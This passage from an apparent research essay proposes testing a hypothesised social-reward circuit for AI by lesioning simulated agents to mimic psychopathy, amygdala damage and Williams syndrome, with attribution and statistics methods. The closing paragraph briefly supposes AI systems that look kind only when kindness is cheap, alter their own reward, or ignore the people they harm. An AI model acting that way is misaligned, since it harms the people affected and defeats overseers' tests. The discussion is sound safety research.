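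Davies is right about the logic, but he concedes a lot by treating a double dissociation as ordinary evidence. Its strength then depends on how well rival theories explain it, and a researcher has to build and test those rivals. Van Orden's complaint about pure cases also still partly holds, because a modeller who drops every patient who does not fit the lesion has the same freedom as a researcher who keeps looking for a purer case.

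In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Suppose they share 98 parts and each has one part of its own. Damage to either unshared part abolishes only the task that uses it, so the two lesions together produce a perfect double dissociation. This correctly shows that the tasks differ somewhere, but it doesn't show that their mechanisms are nearly the same.

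One part can also produce opposite deficits if it can go wrong in two directions. An example is an agent's wariness of strangers, with invented scores for making friends and avoiding cheats.

| Agent | Making friends | Avoiding cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wariness | 80 | 80 |
| Too little wariness | 95 | 30 |
| Too much wariness | 30 | 95 |
| Noisy perception | 50 | 50 |

The second and third agents look like a double dissociation between two abilities, though they differ in only one setting. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stricter criterion, the reversed association, which builds on work by John Dunn and Kim Kirsner. In the first three rows, whichever agent is better at one task is worse at the other, and a single setting can explain that. The fourth agent is worse than the first at both tasks. No single setting that always trades one ability against the other can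 produce all four rows, so something else must vary too. The contrast between Williams syndrome and the duplication of the same genes may reflect one setting moved in opposite directions, which is a reason not to treat it as evidence for two social systems.

Davies lists two further assumptions behind lesion studies. The first is that all healthy people have the same basic mental components. The second, which the psychologist Max Coltheart calls subtractivity, is that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones. Both hold in a simulated agent if every copy has the same design and learning is off. Both are less secure if learning stays on, and Karmiloff-Smith objects that a developmental disorder may violate subtractivity from the start.

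### Damaging parts in combination

Single lesions miss parts that can replace each other. If an agent can detect distress from either a face or a voice, cutting either input alone may change nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) note that most biological studies alter one element at a time and often see little effect. The remedy is to damage parts in many combinations and work out how much each contributes.

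*Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) introduces an early method that gives every neuron a contribution value. To predict performance after a lesion, the method adds up the values of the surviving neurons and uses a curve to convert the total into a performance level. It adjusts the values and the curve in turn until the predictions match the results of the lesions already tried.

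Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first applied the new method to a network of ten neurons they had designed, so they knew how important each neuron was. Single lesions failed to detect the importance of three neurons that could stand in for others, but the new method detected it from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of damage. Its predictions of the network's performance under 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results. It did almost as well or better on three networks that had evolved to control simulated foraging agents. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concludes that even simple neural systems must be analyzed with lesions in combination.

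In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) replaced the contribution values with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the total when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose an agent helps ten times a day if it has arousal and can read distress from a face or a voice. These three parts can be added in six orders. Arousal completes a working agent in four of them, face reading in one and voice reading in one.

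| Part | Acts of help lost after a single lesion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 10 | 6.7 |
| Face reading | 0 | 1.7 |
| Voice reading | 0 | 1.7 |

The Shapley values add up to 10 apart from rounding, and they assign part of that total to both face reading and voice reading, whose contributions don't show up in the single lesions. The values do not show that the two forms of reading can replace each other. An experimenter has to examine the pair to see that losing both reduces help by ten acts, although losing either one alone does not reduce it.

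Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used this approach partly in response to Jonas and Kording. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people. When they lesioned one element at a time, removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion. Presumably the neuron kept sending faulty signals without this connection, while removing it stopped its signals altogether. When they lesioned elements in combination, they found that neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

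A part that malfunctions can therefore do more harm than a part that is absent. This matters when choosing whether to model a disorder by removing a part or distorting it. The amygdala tissue S.M. has lost sends no signals, while the amygdala of a person with Williams syndrome sends unusual ones.

The method also works on very large systems. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters and 256 components called experts. The model averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy on simple questions about arithmetic, languages and capital cities, and removing one expert cut that accuracy by 16 per cent. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14 per cent. When the 40 that contributed most were removed, it could not solve any of these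 problems.

Dixit and colleagues also found that a network's training affects how it fails. They trained networks of 200 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with a common technique that penalises large connection strengths. All scored above 90 per cent when intact. After losing their 40 most important neurons, the networks trained with the penalty fell to chance, while those trained without it still scored about 50 per cent. Two agents with the same social-drive circuit could differ in this way, so a fair comparison of circuits must use the same training methods for both.

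Byrnes's circuit is small enough to test every combination of lesions. If it had nine parts that an experimenter could switch off, there would be 512 combinations. But dividing the credit for helping among the parts would not identify the innate signals. In the formula social reward = C × A × F × P, the reward is zero if any of the four values is zero, so each would receive exactly a quarter of the credit. Telling them apart would still require the tests described earlier, such as a sudden bang or an encounter with an enemy.

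Combined damage also makes the patient data harder to interpret. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, took the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented a function that depended on one or two of them. Methods that examine one area at a time wrongly implicated several areas, even when only one mattered, probably because a stroke tends to damage neighbouring areas together. Two methods that analyse all the areas jointly did considerably better, although an earlier comparison by other researchers found no clear advantage for such methods.

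### How much a match should count

How strongly a match supports a theory depends on whether other theories also predicted it. The following calculations illustrate this with invented probabilities.

Suppose a lesioned agent has a 0.8 probability of matching the patients if Byrnes's circuit is right, and a 0.6 probability if a rival theory is right. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of the circuit by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. If the probability under the rival theory is only 0.1, a match multiplies the odds by 8. The table shows the effect on someone who initially gives the circuit a 20 per cent chance of being right and the rival 80 per cent.

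| Rival's probability of a match | Belief in the circuit after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 5% |

Many theories predict that a damaged agent will approach strangers, so a match on that test belongs in the first row. Reduced concern alongside normal judgement of faces is harder to explain by a general loss of fear, so a match there might belong in the second. Three independent matches of the first kind multiply the odds by only 2.4, far less than a single match of the second kind. The calculation compares only two theories, so the one with the better odds is still wrong if a third is true.

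Luck is the other problem. An experimenter might try lesions of nine parts, at five strengths, before or after training, which makes 90 lesions. If each has a 2 per cent chance of matching a patient profile by luck, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or about 84 per cent. An experimenter who searches through the 90 lesions and reports the best one will therefore usually have something to report, even if the circuit is completely wrong.

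Matching all three clinical groups doesn't rule out luck if the experimenter can search freely for a matching lesion each time. The chance of finding a lucky match for every group is then about 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or 59 per cent. If the experimenter instead names one lesion per group in advance, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million.

Assuming independence overstates the risk somewhat, because a slightly stronger lesion usually has similar effects. If all five strengths of a lesion always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 18 independent chances, and the probability of a false match would be about 30 per cent, which is still too high.

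A more detailed profile also reduces the risk of a false match. To keep the chance of any false match among 90 lesions at 5 per cent, each lesion must have no more than about a 1 in 1,750 chance of matching by luck. If a damaged agent could do worse, better or normally on each test, and the three results were equally likely by chance, seven tests would be enough, because they allow 2,187 possible patterns. The table of clinical profiles has seven tests, but three cells are empty for Williams syndrome, and several others rest on one patient or on anecdotes. Results on related tests also tend to be correlated, so in practice the profile would have to be longer.

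### A design for the experiment

The experimenters should first build the intact agent and adjust it only to fit healthy behaviour. It should become wary of strangers, help friends in distress when this takes a moderate sacrifice, and care less about people it hardly knows. They should then leave its design unchanged, because any later adjustment could let knowledge of the patients influence it.

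Next they should write down the lesions and the effect they expect from each. The table gives an example based on the circuit and the clinical evidence.

| Group | Lesion | Timing | Main prediction | Should stay normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Weaken the effect of arousal on social reward | Before training | Helps a friend only when help is cheap | Judgement of faces |
| Amygdala damage | Delete the predictor that raises arousal | After training, and gradually during it | Works equally hard for a friend and an acquaintance in the room | Panic when short of air |
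| Williams syndrome | Weaken learning of social threat | Before training | Stays calm when a known cheat arrives | Fear of non-social dangers |

These predictions can fail. The first lesion should reduce enjoyment of admiration, for example, but psychopathic traits do not seem to reduce it in people. The circuit's designer might be tempted to leave admiration out of the tests for that reason, so someone else should choose the tests.

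Each lesion needs a sham version that does as much damage to a part that is irrelevant under the theory. Experimenters can match the damage by number of connections or by amount of activity, as with the sham lesions in Zhang's chaser, and should try both. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) removes a group of neurons from an image classifier, then measures how far accuracy falls overall and how unevenly the fall affects different kinds of image. Both measures would suit this comparison. A real lesion of a social drive should have a more uneven effect than its sham, with large losses on social tests and small ones elsewhere.

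Non-social tests would serve the same purpose as Asada's coat rack. If the damaged agent walks right up to a stranger, the experimenters should check whether it does the same with an object of the same size. If it stops helping when helping takes a certain amount of effort, they should measure how hard it will work for its own food, because an agent that has lost interest in everything is not a model of callousness.

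Testing several strengths of damage would show whether a deficit grows smoothly or appears suddenly at a threshold. The agents also need different random starting points, for the same reason as the reading networks did. Twenty copies would be a reasonable minimum, but even if all 20 showed the deficit, the true proportion could be as low as about 86 per cent. Twenty copies for each of the 90 lesions above would require 1,800 damaged agents, and the shams would double that. This seems manageable for agents as small as Yoshida and Man's. The experimenters should publish the failures along with the successes.

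A rival circuit should go through the same procedure. One candidate is Yoshida and Man's half-weight term, which has no arousal and no friend-enemy value. Another would respond innately to particular cries and expressions, as Byrnes suggests rats might. The lesions cannot be identical, because the rival lacks some of the parts. To keep the test fair, the rival's supporters could choose its lesions, also in advance, and have the same number of attempts. If the simpler circuit matched the patients equally well, the results would not support the additional parts of Byrnes's circuit.

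The experimenters should keep one clinical group out of the design until the end. Williams syndrome is a good choice because its cause is known and its profile differs most from psychopathy. They could use psychopathy and amygdala damage to settle uncertain details, such as whether arousal has a special role in social reward, and then run the Williams lesion once.

Holding back a published profile is only a partial safeguard, because the programmers will probably have read about it. Tests that nobody has yet run on patients would be better, such as the rigged game with a cheat for people with Williams syndrome, or the effort test with a friend in the room for amygdala patients. The modellers could publish the agent's results before clinicians collect the patient data, the order that Armony's group reportedly followed with its rats.

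### Matching patients, explaining brains and building safe machines

A successful match would show directly that the circuit can produce the clinical patterns. This matters because nobody can yet be sure that Byrnes's account works at all when a programmer fills in the missing details, and because a circuit that could not produce these patterns under any plausible damage would be a poor candidate for the human one.

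A match would not settle whether the human brain uses the circuit, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith found two unrelated faults that both reproduced the language profile of Williams syndrome. Evidence from the brain could narrow the choice. Davies argues that the location of patients' damage can favor one psychological theory over another, and Byrnes's theory makes claims about location. Researchers could look for neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to thinking about another individual, and check whether silencing them in an animal removes concern for companions but not interest in food. If a thorough search found no such neurons, even a perfect match in simulation would do little to support the claim that the brain uses the circuit.

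Safety depends on neither of these claims alone. An AI could have a well-behaved social drive that works quite differently from the human one. It could also have an exact copy of the human circuit and still be dangerous, since people with intact circuits start wars and cheat their friends. Byrnes would leave spite out of an AI's drives, and he worries that strong sympathy could lead a powerful machine to force pleasure on people. Studying the three clinical groups could not reveal that risk, because no patient has the power to act on such a wish.

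The lesions could still give engineers some useful warnings. A machine with the profile of psychopathy, which understands people well but has little concern for them, resembles the one in Byrnes's opening scenario. If weak arousal produced this profile in simulation, engineers would know to measure that signal. They would also know that a machine can look kind in tests that require little sacrifice and fail when kindness requires more. Two-player games with food and simple sacrifices cannot show how a far more capable system would behave, particularly one that could alter its own reward or learn to look away from the people it harms. Engineers would have to test the intact system for those failures directly, even if its lesioned copies resembled patients.
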